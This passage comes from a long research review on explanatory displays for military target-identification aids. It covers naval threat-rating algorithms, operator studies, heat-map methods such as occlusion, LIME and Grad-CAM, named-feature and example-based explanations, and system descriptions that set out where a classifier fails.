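| Air route | Inside it | Yes | 90% | 2.3 |
| Radar emissions | Weather radar | Yes | 90% | 2.3 |
| Speed | 250 knots | Yes | 95% | 2.5 |
| Course | Along the route | Yes | 100% | 2.5 |

The algorithm goes on to check speed and course because the altitude is low. If the aircraft were flying at 500 knots, too fast for an airliner at that height, the rating would jump to 4.1, the fit would drop further, and the algorithm would look for more cues.

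Liebhaber and Feher proposed a display, the Threat Window, that would list every cue with its value. Bars on the left would show how much each cue raised the rating, and bars on the right how much each cue lowered it. In this example, the bar for altitude would be four times as long as the bar for speed. An officer who knew that the flight had taken off ten minutes earlier would see that the main concern, altitude, had an innocent explanation because the aircraft was still climbing. On the *Vincennes*, such a window might have put the supposed military transponder code next to the altitude reading, so that one officer could question both.

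The researchers tested the algorithm by comparing its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. They found a correlation of 0.708, which means the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. That is respectable, because the participants also differed from one another and the algorithm stayed within their range. But a correlation of that size would produce the reported significance level, *p* = 0.022, with only ten data points, so the comparison was probably small.

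It also measured agreement with officers, and officers can be wrong. Officers in these studies didn't switch templates when the data conflicted with the one they had. In about 36% of cases with unexpected data, they explained the conflict away by attributing the reading to another cause or guessing at the pilot's intent. A single surprising value among the six critical cues could change their rating, whatever the overall pattern. This resembles the "scenario fulfillment" that navy medical officers suspected on the *Vincennes*. An algorithm that copies experienced officers will give reasons they find natural, but it may also repeat their mistakes, and its reasons will then seem convincing in the cases where someone should object.

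### What officers asked for

Air-defence officers made fairly consistent requests in two earlier rounds of interviews about the TADMUS prototype, conducted by Miller and colleagues in 1992 and Rummel in 1995. According to Liebhaber and Feher, Miller's officers wanted the display to show how threatening a track was and to give a rationale. They also wanted to compare rival hypotheses, to see base rates so they could judge how typical an event was, and to have all the relevant information on the screen near the track. Rummel's officers wanted raw data to verify the system's output and a full list of the evidence for the current hypothesis, though not as letters and numbers.

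In 2001, other officers told Liebhaber and Feher that the threat rating should appear as a picture or as the word High, Medium or Low. The officers also asked for a history of the rating, and for a history of track numbers in case one aircraft was given more than one number, as Flight 655 was, according to Cox.

This view allows for some numbers. The officers distrusted a number for "threat" because threat is a judgement, but they didn't object to seeing an altitude in feet or a speed in knots. Those who asked for base rates wanted some of the same information that defenders of the score want. An image classifier's confidence score falls between these two kinds of number, since developers can test its accuracy but it isn't a measurement of the vehicle.

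An experiment on cockpit displays gives some support to the request for raw data. In *Information fusion for situation awareness in the cockpit*, six pilots with at least ten years' flying experience steered a simulated jet towards a fixed location and estimated where that location was, during the flight and again five minutes afterwards. The display either merged the sensor information, merged it but let the pilot call up the underlying data, or left it unmerged. The results suggested that merging the information without giving access to the underlying data could harm the pilots' performance and their memory of the location. However, the sample was very small, and finding a location is a different task from identifying a target.

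In *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues later interviewed operators of threat-evaluation systems about whether and how such systems should display their uncertainty and reasoning. They noted that many guidelines had been proposed for these systems, but there was little research on how to make them understandable to operators. As with the JSTARS questionnaires, the answers can't show whether operators would decide better with such displays. Liebhaber and Feher also acknowledged that their own window still needed a study with users.

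### Experiments with pilots

British researchers tested explanatory displays in simulated air combat. In Bunting, Selcon and colleagues (1997), *Validation of the Explanatory Concept for Decision Support in Air-to-Air Combat*, military pilots fought head-to-head at distances too great to see the opponent. The display explained the danger by drawing "launch success zones", the areas where a missile launched by an aircraft can be expected to succeed. One version showed the zones of both aircraft, another only the enemy's, and a third neither.

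Pilots attacked better and understood the situation better when the display showed both zones, but they evaded better when it showed only the enemy's zone. An evading pilot mainly needs to know where the enemy's missile can reach, and the other zone may have been a distraction. The best explanation therefore depended on what the pilot was trying to do, even with the same aircraft and data. Similarly, an analyst checking an identification and a commander approving a strike probably need different explanations.

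Pilots may not need to see the full zone either. Stedmon and Selcon compared it with simpler formats that showed the zone along one axis, along two axes or as a circle. They measured response times, errors, memory and the pilots' own ratings of their awareness, and concluded that the simpler formats may well be useful.

These displays gave pilots no reasons for an identification. They showed the implications of data the pilots already had, and contained no faulty conclusions for them to catch. A related pair of experiments came closer to the analyst's problem. The researchers developed the scenarios in discussions with Royal Air Force aircrew. The basic display gave each hostile aircraft's type, speed and direction. Other versions added an explanation of the aircraft's missile zones in text, graphics, or both.

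In the first experiment, participants had to pick the most dangerous of three hostile aircraft. Those with low trust in the system made fewer correct decisions than those with high trust, especially when the explanation was text alone. Participants also remembered the hostile aircraft less well when they had explanations than when they had only the basic display, perhaps because they paid less attention to the aircraft while reading.

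In the second experiment, participants judged whether the explanation itself was correct, and they couldn't identify incorrect explanations written as text. This is a serious problem for the argument that operators will find the faulty item if an aid lists its reasons. A sentence about a missile's range is easy to read but hard to check, because the reader has to reconstruct the geometry to see the mistake. If the range is drawn as a zone around an aircraft, it can at least look wrong. "Cylinder on rear deck" is easier to check than either, as long as the analyst has the picture and can see the deck.

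Helldin later studied identification directly, in an experiment with fighter pilots who classified objects using one of three displays. The first gave information about the object as text. The second added the aid's suggestion of what the object was. The third added a graph that compared the sensor readings with past values for that class of object, with their uncertainty. Pilots made the most correct classifications with the third display and trusted it most. Both displays with a suggestion made them slower than the text alone, and the graph slightly increased their workload. They were about equally confident in their decisions with all three.

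This result best supports the view that operators need reasons, because pilots who saw the evidence classified more objects correctly. However, Chan (2017) points out in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* that the third display held much more information than the others. The pilots may have done better because they had more data about the object, whether or not the graph revealed anything about how the aid had reached its answer. The pilots thought more training would help them decide better and faster. Helldin's doctoral thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, which covers several kinds of work, similarly concludes that such displays can improve performance and help operators trust a system to the right degree, but may also add to their work and slow their decisions.

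### When the operator knows something the aid doesn't

Chan's own experiment comes close to directly testing the argument about the harpoon, because the aid made mistakes only when it lacked information that the participant had. The participants were 27 staff of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, civilians with little or no experience of the task, which was to identify ships as friendly, neutral or suspect. The aid used sensors aboard a drone, and the participant could also see the ship's own radar and the identity that each vessel broadcast. In each session, the aid made 14 correct recommendations and 6 wrong ones, and in all 6 the radar or the broadcast would have changed the answer.

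Each participant worked with three displays. The basic one showed the recommendation, with a coloured marker for each of three kinds of evidence: what the vessel looked like, its speed and course, and its electronic emissions. The second added text explaining the aid's reasoning about each kind of evidence, and the third added both this text and a projection for each kind.

| | Basic display | With reasons | With reasons and projections |
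|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right recommendations | 83.9% | 93.7% | 97.6% |
| Rejected wrong recommendations and gave the right answer | 82.7% | 75.9% | 81.5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 2.23 | 2.66 |
| Response criterion | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| Time to reject a wrong recommendation correctly | 25.6 s | 33.1 s | 33.0 s |

Adding reasons made participants readier to agree, but the small rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance. When the display also gave projections, sensitivity rose reliably. Participants became better at accepting correct recommendations but not at catching wrong ones, and catching one took them over seven seconds longer than with the basic display. With only six wrong recommendations per session, Chan could have missed a modest effect. But if the argument for giving reasons were right, the benefit should have been clear here, because participants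 always had the missing information in front of them.

Chan suggests that people may feel they need a stronger argument to overrule an aid that has given reasons. The kind of reasons may also have mattered. The aid always analysed its own data correctly, so participants who checked its reasons would have found them to be true, and nothing in those reasons pointed to the radar or the broadcast identity. In the example of the pipe beside the road, the list of reasons helps because it contains a false item. When the problem is something missing from the list, a line such as "ship's radar: not used" may help the operator more. Hutchins and colleagues designed the Basis for Assessment to make officers aware of absent data as well as the data they had.

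### Answering "why not?"

Operators who doubt a recommendation usually have an alternative in mind. For example, an analyst who suspects that a vehicle is a tanker wants to know why the system identified it as a launcher instead. Pointing to the cylinder on its rear deck doesn't explain this, because a tanker has one too.

Irandoust and Benaskeur, in *Argumentation-based Decision Support in Naval Command & Control*, designed an aid for the Canadian navy that prepares for such questions. It deals with the order in which a ship should engage several threats, a step that comes after identification. The aid scores each threat by how many options the ship has against it at a given time. To score a sequence, it multiplies the first threat's score now by the second threat's score when the first engagement will end.

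Suppose missiles A and B are approaching, and B is more dangerous. The ship has three options against B now, but by the time it has dealt with B, A will have entered the fire-control radar's blind zone and the ship will have no options against it. Engaging B first therefore scores 3 × 0 = 0. If the ship has two options against A now and will still have two against B afterwards, engaging A first scores 2 × 2 = 4, so the aid recommends that order. An officer who expected to start with the more dangerous missile will ask why, and the aid can display the reason because it stored the constraint that ruled out engaging B first.

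The aid divides constraints into those that nobody on board can change, such as the rules of engagement, and those that someone might be able to relax. A constraint of the first kind is enough of an explanation, so the aid shows only that. Otherwise, it shows the constraints that the officer is most likely to raise, perhaps two of them, and leaves out the rest unless the officer asks. For example, it might report that a threat is in the blind zone of the only free radar, and that the other radar has a different target. If the officer asks why the ship can't wait, the aid could answer that by then the threat will also be out of the weapon's range. If the officer asks why the ship can't turn, it could answer that turning would put more dangerous objects in the blind zone. This keeps the first explanation short for an officer who has no objection.

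For identification, the equivalent answer would be the feature that separates the two candidates, for example "a tanker would have hoses and valves at the rear, and none are visible". That answer is useful even when the aid is wrong, because the analyst knows where to look.

But Irandoust and Benaskeur describe a design without testing it on users, and its purpose is to overcome the operator's reluctance. The aid selects the arguments it predicts will be most persuasive. An operator trying to catch a mistake would be helped more by seeing the weakest argument for the identification. The same database could probably supply it if designers ranked the arguments by how likely they are to be wrong.

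### Aids that have no named cues

All the naval designs rely on rules that people wrote in terms of named cues. The threat algorithm adds to its score for a low altitude, so a bar labelled "altitude" shows part of the calculation. Liebhaber and Feher required the window to list the same cues that the algorithm uses. A neural network instead turns millions of pixel values into a score through millions of learned weights, and there may be no step that corresponds to a cylinder or an axle.

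Opponents can therefore argue that evidence lists suit an earlier kind of machine. Getting a list of reasons from a neural network requires a second method, such as a heat map, which may pick out things that had little to do with the score. The sum at the start of this section then no longer applies. The analyst can cross out "cylinder", but there is no 9 to subtract, and the network might have given the same score without the cylinder.

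This is a strong objection to lists presented as the network's reasoning. It is weaker against the raw data, base rates and rival hypotheses that officers also asked for. These are information about the object and its surroundings, and a display can provide them however the aid works. An analyst can measure a vehicle in a radar picture and compare its length with that of a known launcher. The graph of past sensor values in Helldin's third display was useful in much the same way. But the analyst can't tell from such information whether the network has already taken the vehicle's length into account, so the risk of double counting remains.

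An evidence list is also possible when an identification combines a picture with other sources, such as the vehicle's movements or an intelligence report, because designers can still write the rules for combining them. The network's score then becomes one line in the list. An analyst who reads "image classifier: launcher, 0.87" above "no launcher unit reported in this district" can tell that these two lines conflict, but not what in the picture led to the score.

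## Reasons taken from image classifiers: heat maps, named features and written text

An image classifier doesn't store reasons for its scores, so developers have to work out what in the picture led to a score of 0.87. Most image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The first layer compares each small patch of the picture with a set of learned patterns, such as a bright edge, and produces a high number wherever one matches. The next layer compares those numbers with its own learned patterns, and so on through perhaps dozens of layers. Training adjusts the patterns only to get the labels right, so a cylinder's effect on the score may be spread across hundreds of numbers that pipes, logs and shadows also affect.

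Researchers therefore produce reasons after the fact, by running further calculations on the finished network. Much of this work came from the Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents* (Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, 2022) describes the programme's three approaches. Some teams tried to make deep networks learn features that people could understand. Others built models simple enough to inspect directly. A third group treated a finished model as a closed box and inferred an explainable approximation from its behaviour.

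The programme also produced a software toolkit, and the company Kitware led its development. Kitware's *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022) uses it to compare two detectors that marked pedestrians in aerial pictures with similarly high confidence. One responded mainly to heads and feet, and the other to torsos. A developer who expects walls to hide people's feet might prefer the second.

For the vehicle on the country road, the main kinds of explanation could look like this:

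| Kind | On the screen | What the analyst can check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Shading over the rear deck | Whether the shaded area is part of the vehicle | Whether the network responded to the cylinder, its shadow or the paint |
| Named features | "Raised launch tube, long chassis" | Whether the vehicle has them | Whether they produced the score |
| Similar examples | Five earlier pictures with verified labels | Whether the vehicle looks more like the launchers or the tankers | What makes the pictures similar to the network |
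| Written text | "The long cylinder and four axles are typical of a launcher" | Whether each statement is true of the picture | Whether the cylinder and axles affected the identification |

### How a heat map is made

The simplest method is occlusion, which covers part of the picture and measures how far the score falls:

importance of a patch = score for the original picture − score with the patch covered

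The computer places a plain grey square over one corner of the picture, runs the network again, records the new score, and moves the square along. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels and a square 16 pixels wide require 196 extra runs. The computer then shades each patch according to its importance. For the vehicle marked 0.87, some of the results might be:

| Patch covered | New score | Importance |
|---|---|---|
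| Cylinder on the rear deck | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Two of the axles | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| Cab | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Road beside the vehicle | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Trees behind it | 0.89 | −0.02 |

The heat map would be darkest over the cylinder. Covering the cylinder with a grey square reduces the odds from about 6.7 to 0.75, the same factor of nine that it had in the evidence list of the previous section. So occlusion partly answers the objection that a network gives the analyst nothing to subtract. But this factor is less reliable than one from an evidence list. The network may never have trained on vehicles with grey squares on them, so some of the drop may come from the square itself rather than from the loss of the cylinder. The factors also may not multiply, because the network can respond to a cylinder and axles together in a way that it doesn't respond to either alone.

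Occlusion can also miss a feature. If either the cylinder or the axles is enough for a high score, covering only one barely changes the score, and the map leaves both pale. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) deals with this by searching for several sets of patches that are each sufficient for the classification. In 80% of the pictures, the search found such a set using only a fifth of the patches. The display then shows these alternatives and how the score changes when some patches are missing.

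Two related methods, LIME and SHAP, hide many parts of the picture at once. LIME divides the picture into regions of similar colour and runs the network on many copies, each with a random selection of regions replaced by a uniform colour. It then approximates the network's scores with a simple sum, in which each visible region adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and displays the regions with the largest amounts. SHAP also runs the network on altered copies, but divides the score itself into a contribution from each region.

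Grad-CAM uses the network's internal values, so it needs no altered copies of the picture. In the last convolutional layer, each learned pattern *k* has a coarse grid of numbers, *A*ₖ, showing where in the picture the pattern was matched. Let *y* be the network's raw score for "launcher".

- weight of pattern *k* = the average, over all cells of its grid, of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ
- heat at a cell = the larger of 0 and the sum, over all patterns, of weight × *A*ₖ at that cell

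The derivative ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ is how much the launcher number would rise if the match at that cell were slightly stronger. Suppose one pattern responds to long tubes, with a weight of 0.4, and another responds to hoses, with a weight of −0.2. At a cell on the rear deck where the tube pattern has the value 3 and the hose pattern 1, the heat is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0. At a cell with no tube and a hose value of 4, the sum is −0.8, so the heat is 0. The map leaves these hoses blank because they count against a launcher, but an analyst trying to tell a launcher from a tanker would particularly want to see them.

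Grad-CAM's grid also limits the detail of its heat maps. In ResNet50, a widely used network, the grid has only 7 × 7 cells for a standard picture, so one cell may cover most of a small vehicle. Strategic AI Services' slides on US Army ground vehicles, *Enhancing Trust in AI Powered Situational Awareness Systems* (2024), note that Grad-CAM requires access to the network's weights, which a supplier may keep secret. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP need only inputs and outputs.

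Stramandinoli and colleagues at the defence company Raytheon tried to get round this with a second network that stands in for the closed one. They trained it to count engines in satellite pictures of aircraft, then applied Grad-CAM to it. Some of the maps were sensible, highlighting wings, tails and engines. Others highlighted a single wing or the edge of the picture, and a similar network for counting tail fins produced few hot spots. Even a good map shows only what the stand-in responded to, and the two networks can give the same answer for different reasons, as Kitware's pedestrian detectors did.

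### What people learn from heat maps

People who understand how a network works should be able to predict its answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested how well 64 participants with technical backgrounds could predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 pictures. For each prediction, they saw 12 similar pictures with the network's answers, some right and some wrong. Half also saw heat maps of those 12 pictures, with red for areas that supported the answer and blue for areas against it.

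Participants with heat maps predicted 60.7% of the answers correctly, against 55.1% without them, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Showing the network's scores made no significant difference. The maps helped participants identify some of the features the network was sensitive to. For horses, participants with maps mentioned legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and background less often.

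Participants still couldn't tell when the network would fail. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections but fewer than half of its mistakes, though the test set wasn't balanced well enough for a firm comparison. The study suggests some reasons. A heat map can shade only things that have a place in the picture, so it can't show overall contrast or poor light, and it may draw attention away from them. It also can't shade a missing feature. When the network failed to find a horse, the map was often almost blank. The shading also doesn't show whether losing the horse's legs would lower the score by 0.1 or by 0.6. Occlusion computes this figure, but a display that shows only colours hides it.

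The choice of heat-map method also matters, though less than promoters of these methods might hope. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and Guided Backpropagation, which mostly traces the edges of important features. The analysis covered 166 people with degrees in information or communication technology, each of whom saw maps from only one method. In each of 12 rounds, participants looked at three pictures of one class with their heat maps, estimated how often the network classified that class correctly, and predicted which of six more pictures it would get right.

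| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Grad-CAM did significantly better than both other methods on the estimates, and better than LIME on the single pictures. Participants trusted the three kinds of heat map about equally and were equally satisfied with them, so asking people which they liked would not have identified the most useful one. Kares and colleagues had no group without heat maps, so their experiment ranks the methods but does not show that any of them is better than having no heat map.

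These participants were judging a network's abilities, whereas an operator has to judge an object. In *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, Richard and colleagues (2024) tested heat maps in a military task of that kind, hunting for mines on the seabed. The images came from synthetic aperture sonar, which combines echoes from many positions along a vehicle's path into one detailed image. Convolutional networks classify such images almost as well as human experts, but the researchers note that mine-warfare crews still hardly accept them. Explanations were meant to increase that acceptance.

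The researchers first used several after-the-fact methods to produce heat maps of the sonar images, then compared the results. Operators then classified images with different levels of assistance, from none to an aid that showed its classification with a heat map. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, which appears to describe the same tests, lists the measures: the probability of a correct classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken, and the operators' opinions.

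The heat maps slowed operators down without improving the quality of the classifications. Half of the operators still saw some use in them.

This is the most direct evidence on heat maps for target identification, and it's unfavourable, probably because the operators already knew where to look. A sonar image of a possible mine contains an object and its acoustic shadow. A trained operator learns nothing new from a map that shades the object, but still takes time to look at it. The finding is unfavourable even though half the operators approved of the maps, because people can like an explanation that doesn't improve their performance. DARPA's programme had good reason to measure satisfaction, understanding and performance separately. A navy that only interviewed its operators could easily decide to buy the maps. The maps might also make crews more willing to use an accurate aid, which could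 be worth the delay if crews would otherwise ignore it.

A more informative picture can help people understand a classifier, but it can also slow them down. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that ordinary heat maps didn't change how long people took, while a display of alternative sets of patches made them 70% slower but significantly improved their understanding of the network. An earlier version of the display had made them 140% slower without improving their performance, because they spent much of the time matching patches in the picture to patches in the display. Adding arrows to connect the two cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%. An analyst preparing a target file may be able to take 70% longer, but a crew with seven minutes probably can't.

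### Named features

Stramandinoli and colleagues think that pixel overlays are a poor way to explain an identification to an analyst, who thinks in terms of engines, wings and launch tubes and would use those words with a colleague. With a heat map, the analyst has to infer which feature a patch of colour represents, and may get it wrong. Shading on the rear deck could mean "long cylinder", "cylinder at an angle" or "dark paint". In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues similarly argue that heat maps offer little to people unfamiliar with deep learning, and that an aid should explain a picture as experts do to one another, to apprentices and to novices.

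The argument is plausible, but Stramandinoli and colleagues didn't test it on analysts. It also creates a technical problem, because someone has to connect the words with the network's numbers. One method, called TCAV, does this in four steps:

1. A developer collects pictures that show a feature, such as a raised launch tube, and random pictures for comparison.
2. The computer runs both groups through the network and records the numbers in one of its layers.
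3. It finds the direction in those numbers that best separates the two groups. This direction stands for "raised launch tube".
4. For each launcher picture, it tests whether a small step in that direction would raise the launcher score.

If the score would rise for 180 of 200 launcher pictures, the feature's TCAV value is 0.90. That figure describes how the network treats launchers in general, so it belongs in a system description. For the vehicle on the road, the aid could report the fourth step's result for that one picture, such as "raised launch tube: increases the score". The analyst can then zoom in and see whether the tube is raised.

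TCAV's results depend heavily on which pictures the developer chooses. If all the raised tubes in the first group stand on sand, the direction may partly represent sand. TCAV also tests only the features for which somebody has collected pictures. If nobody collected pictures of tyre tracks, they will not appear on the list, even if the network responds to them.

Another method, ACE, finds features automatically. It cuts pictures into segments, groups the segments that produce similar numbers inside the network, and measures how much each group contributes to the prediction of a class. But a group may not mean anything to a person. A third method, StylEx, generates altered versions of a picture and shows how the classification changes. An analyst might see the same vehicle with a shorter cylinder, now labeled "tanker", which nearly answers the question "why not a tanker?"

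Developers can avoid the translation by building a network that first scores a fixed list of named features and then calculates the class from those scores alone. This follows the DARPA programme's idea of models that people can inspect directly. The analyst could cross out "raised launch tube" and have the aid recalculate, as with the navy's evidence lists. However, people have to label the features in the training pictures, and the aid can't use anything that isn't on the list. The first stage is still a neural network, so the aid gives no reasons for scoring "raised launch tube" at 0.92.

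When an aid uses several sensors, just naming the sensor behind a detection may give the operator a useful reason. *From transparency to trust*, a doctoral project on object detection in defence, plans a method for analysing how much a detection depends on the infrared image and how much on the colour image. An analyst who learned that the aid had identified a "launcher" almost entirely from the infrared image could ask what else in the area might be warm.

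### Similar examples

An aid can also answer "why?" with earlier pictures. The computer takes the list of numbers that the network produces just before its final layer, and compares it with the lists for pictures whose labels people have verified. A common measure of similarity between two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

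The measure is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The 2020 study of cats and horses used it to choose its 12 examples.

Suppose the five training pictures that the network rates as most similar to the vehicle on the road show three launchers and two fuel tankers. The analyst learns that the network rates tankers as similar to the vehicle, which neither the score of 0.87 nor a heat map shading the cylinder would reveal. The analyst can also compare the vehicle with each picture. If even these pictures look nothing like it, the vehicle may be of a kind that the developers never included in the training data. The pictures don't show why the network rates them as similar, though. It may have matched the three launchers because of the cylinder, or because their pictures and the vehicle's all show a dirt road at noon.

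A training picture can resemble the image being classified without having had much influence on the model. *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes a separate family of methods that estimate how much particular training pictures affected the model. These methods would suit a developer looking for a wrongly labelled tanker better than an analyst with little time.

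The choice of examples affects what people think of a system. The 2020 study cites an experiment by Cai and colleagues with a program that recognised sketches. Seeing examples of what they had been asked to draw helped people understand the program and made it seem more capable. Comparisons with other classes didn't always improve people's opinion of the program, possibly because they exposed its limits. Systems that identify targets should probably show operators the examples that expose those limits.

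The operator's expertise also matters. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) gave people after-the-fact explanations of how a network had classified handwritten digits, either familiar ones or ones in Kannada, an Indian script. People struggled to spot the network's mistakes on the unfamiliar digits, although they spent about as long on them as on mistakes with familiar digits (about 15 seconds). An explanation that lets an expert on missile launchers see that the system has mistaken a tanker for a launcher may be useless to an operator who has seldom seen either.

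### Text written by a language model

Written text is the easiest of these explanations to read, but the hardest to trace to the network's computation. Developers can give a language model the picture and the classifier's label and have it write a justification, or they can use a single model that handles both pictures and text to identify the vehicle and explain its answer.

When a separate model writes the explanation, it never receives the classifier's calculation. Given the word "launcher", it can describe a cylinder and four axles because launchers usually have them, even if the classifier responded to the road. Adding a heat map narrows the possibilities, but the model must still infer what the shading means. When the same network produces both the answer and the reasons, the way it generates text doesn't guarantee that the reasons match what produced the answer. If it gives the label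 first, the explanation cannot have affected the label.

Developers can test a written explanation by changing what the model receives. If the text cites the cylinder as a reason for the answer "launcher", they can remove the cylinder from the picture and run the model again. If the answer is still "launcher" and the text now cites the axles just as confidently, the cylinder wasn't necessary for that answer. Because military systems often combine a picture with other material, developers can also add something that shouldn't matter, such as an old report that mentions launchers in the district. If this changes the answer from "tanker" to "launcher" and the text still mentions only the axles, the explanation has left out the decisive reason. An analyst who had read the same report would then count it twice, because the model's answer would look like separate evidence from the picture.

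The analyst can't run such tests during a mission. They can check a stated feature, such as whether the vehicle has four axles, and a false statement is a good reason to look again. A true statement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can describe a tanker accurately and still misidentify it. In the air-combat experiment described earlier, participants failed to identify incorrect written explanations, even though those explanations were much simpler.

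### Whether a heat map matches the network

The faithfulness of a heat map is also uncertain, but researchers have more ways to measure it. In the deletion test, a computer blacks out pixels, starting with those the map marks as most important, and records how the score changes. If the map is faithful, the score should fall quickly. For the vehicle marked 0.87, blacking out the most strongly shaded tenth of the picture might reduce the score to 0.30, while blacking out a random tenth might reduce it only to 0.80. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the most important pixels first, so the score should rise quickly if the map is faithful.

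These tests can rank maps differently. In Kares and colleagues' comparison, Guided Backpropagation did best on deletion and Grad-CAM on insertion. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven mathematical measures, yet people predicted the network's accuracy better with Grad-CAM. Some measures were even misleading. Maps that changed more when the picture changed slightly, which should be a fault, went with better predictions in two of the three groups. So developers can't choose a map for operators by its mathematical scores alone.

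A map may also have little to do with the trained network. Researchers test this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys what it learned, and drawing the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't explain what the network learned. Bauer and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues, who found that some widely used methods fail this test. For instance, a method that mainly traces edges could draw a convincing outline around a vehicle whatever the network had learned. The analyst would see shading in the right place and take it as confirmation.

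The opposite mistake is to reject a map because it looks wrong. Bauer and colleagues, who applied several methods to six classifiers of military vehicles in radar pictures, note that a map can be valid even if it doesn't match an expert's expectations. The network may be using something strange. If the map of a sonar image shades bare seabed instead of the mine, either the heat-map method or the classifier could be at fault, and an operator can't tell which from the map alone. *Can we trust this prediction*, a master's dissertation that compared three methods on 20 sonar images, found that Grad-CAM gave clearer maps than LIME and that all three methods gave more faithful maps for one classifier than for another. A method that works well on one aid may therefore need testing again on the next.

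Heat maps are probably most useful for showing when a network relies on the background. The 2020 study describes a demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, who deliberately trained a classifier on images of wolves in snow and huskies without snow. Heat maps of its mistakes showed that it was responding to the snow, and people who saw them rightly trusted it less. A launcher classifier could go wrong in the same way if most of the launchers in its training images stood on sand.

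Radar classifiers seem to have this weakness too. *PAHD* (Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier built for commanders that shows its most likely classes with their scores and marks the most influential pixels in red. The classifier was correct on 99.2% of the pictures in MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of ten kinds of ground vehicle. The researchers report that correct classifications relied mainly on the vehicle and its radar shadow, while mistakes relied on the background. In one example, the vehicle was a BTR-70, but the aid gave that class 39% and BMP-2 46%, and the red pixels were scattered around the vehicle. *Explainability of deep SAR ATR through feature analysis* (Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, 2020) found that another radar classifier used the shadow less than the vehicle or the background, so an operator can't assume that different aids normally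 rely on the same parts of a picture.

Wijeratne and colleagues advise commanders not to depend on the aid alone when it has made a mistake. Commanders don't know when it has, but they could treat red pixels on the background as a warning. How well this works depends on how often correct classifications also have such maps, and the researchers give a few examples without counts. Suppose the aid classifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 8 wrong, and the maps for all 8 have red pixels mainly on the background. If 5% of the maps for the 992 correct classifications do too, about 58 maps look suspicious, and only 8 of them, or 14%, belong to mistakes. Finding those 8 could still justify a second look at 58 pictures. But Bauer and colleagues also cite Rudin's warning that right and wrong classifications of similar pictures can have similar maps. In that case, some of the 8 mistakes would have red pixels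 on the vehicle, and commanders would get no warning of them.

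## The view that operators need to know how the system was built and where it fails

A target-identification system tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of object and in the same conditions, so an operator who knows one fact about it, such as that it was never tested over snow, can be alert to many separate errors. Some of these errors will occur even when the heat map looks sensible and every item on the evidence list is true.

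*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army report, retells an air crash that illustrates the argument. In December 1995 the crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Cali in Colombia. They typed part of a navigation beacon's code into the flight computer, which listed the matching beacons, and they chose the first one out of habit. That beacon was at Bogotá, several dozen miles behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. The computer had matched the letters correctly, so an explanation of that one result might well have sounded fine. The crew needed to know more generally that two distant beacons could have very similar codes and that the system could list the wrong one first.

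Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues wrote *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review for DARPA's explainability programme. They accept that explanations are partly meant to persuade, but think persuasion should come only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it.

### A description of the launcher detector

Here is a system description for the aid that marked the vehicle on the country road. The figures are fictional but agree with those in the earlier examples.

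| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Marks missile launchers among vehicles on or near roads |
| Inputs | One daylight colour picture; no infrared, radar, movement data or intelligence reports |
| Object types in training | Three models of launcher, fuel tankers, buses, five kinds of lorry; no farm vehicles and no decoys |
| Regions and season | Two desert areas, June to September |
| Age of the data | The newest picture is 26 months old |
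| Test conditions | 10,000 vehicles, clear sky or light haze, camera at least 45° below the horizon |
| Measured errors | Missed 10% of launchers; marked 20% of fuel tankers and 0.8% of other vehicles as launchers |
| Score | Calibrated where one vehicle in five was a launcher |
| Do not use | Over snow, at night, or with the camera at a shallower angle |

The row on inputs helps analysts avoid double counting. An analyst who has read that a launcher unit moved into the valley last night can see from the row that the score doesn't already include that report. The age of the data matters because an enemy may have since bought a new model of launcher or painted an old one differently.

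An analyst who knows the aid's measured errors can predict where it will do badly. Suppose two valleys each contain 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers, and one valley also has a fuel depot.

| | Valley without a depot | Valley with a depot |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 10, of which the aid marks 9 | 10, of which the aid marks 9 |
| Fuel tankers | None | 200, of which the aid marks 40 |
| Other vehicles | 990, of which the aid marks about 8 | 790, of which the aid marks about 6 |
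| Share of marks that are right | 53% | 16% |

Both valleys have the same share of launchers, so correcting the score for that base rate would not account for the difference between them. An analyst who knows about the tankers can account for it with just a map that shows the depot.

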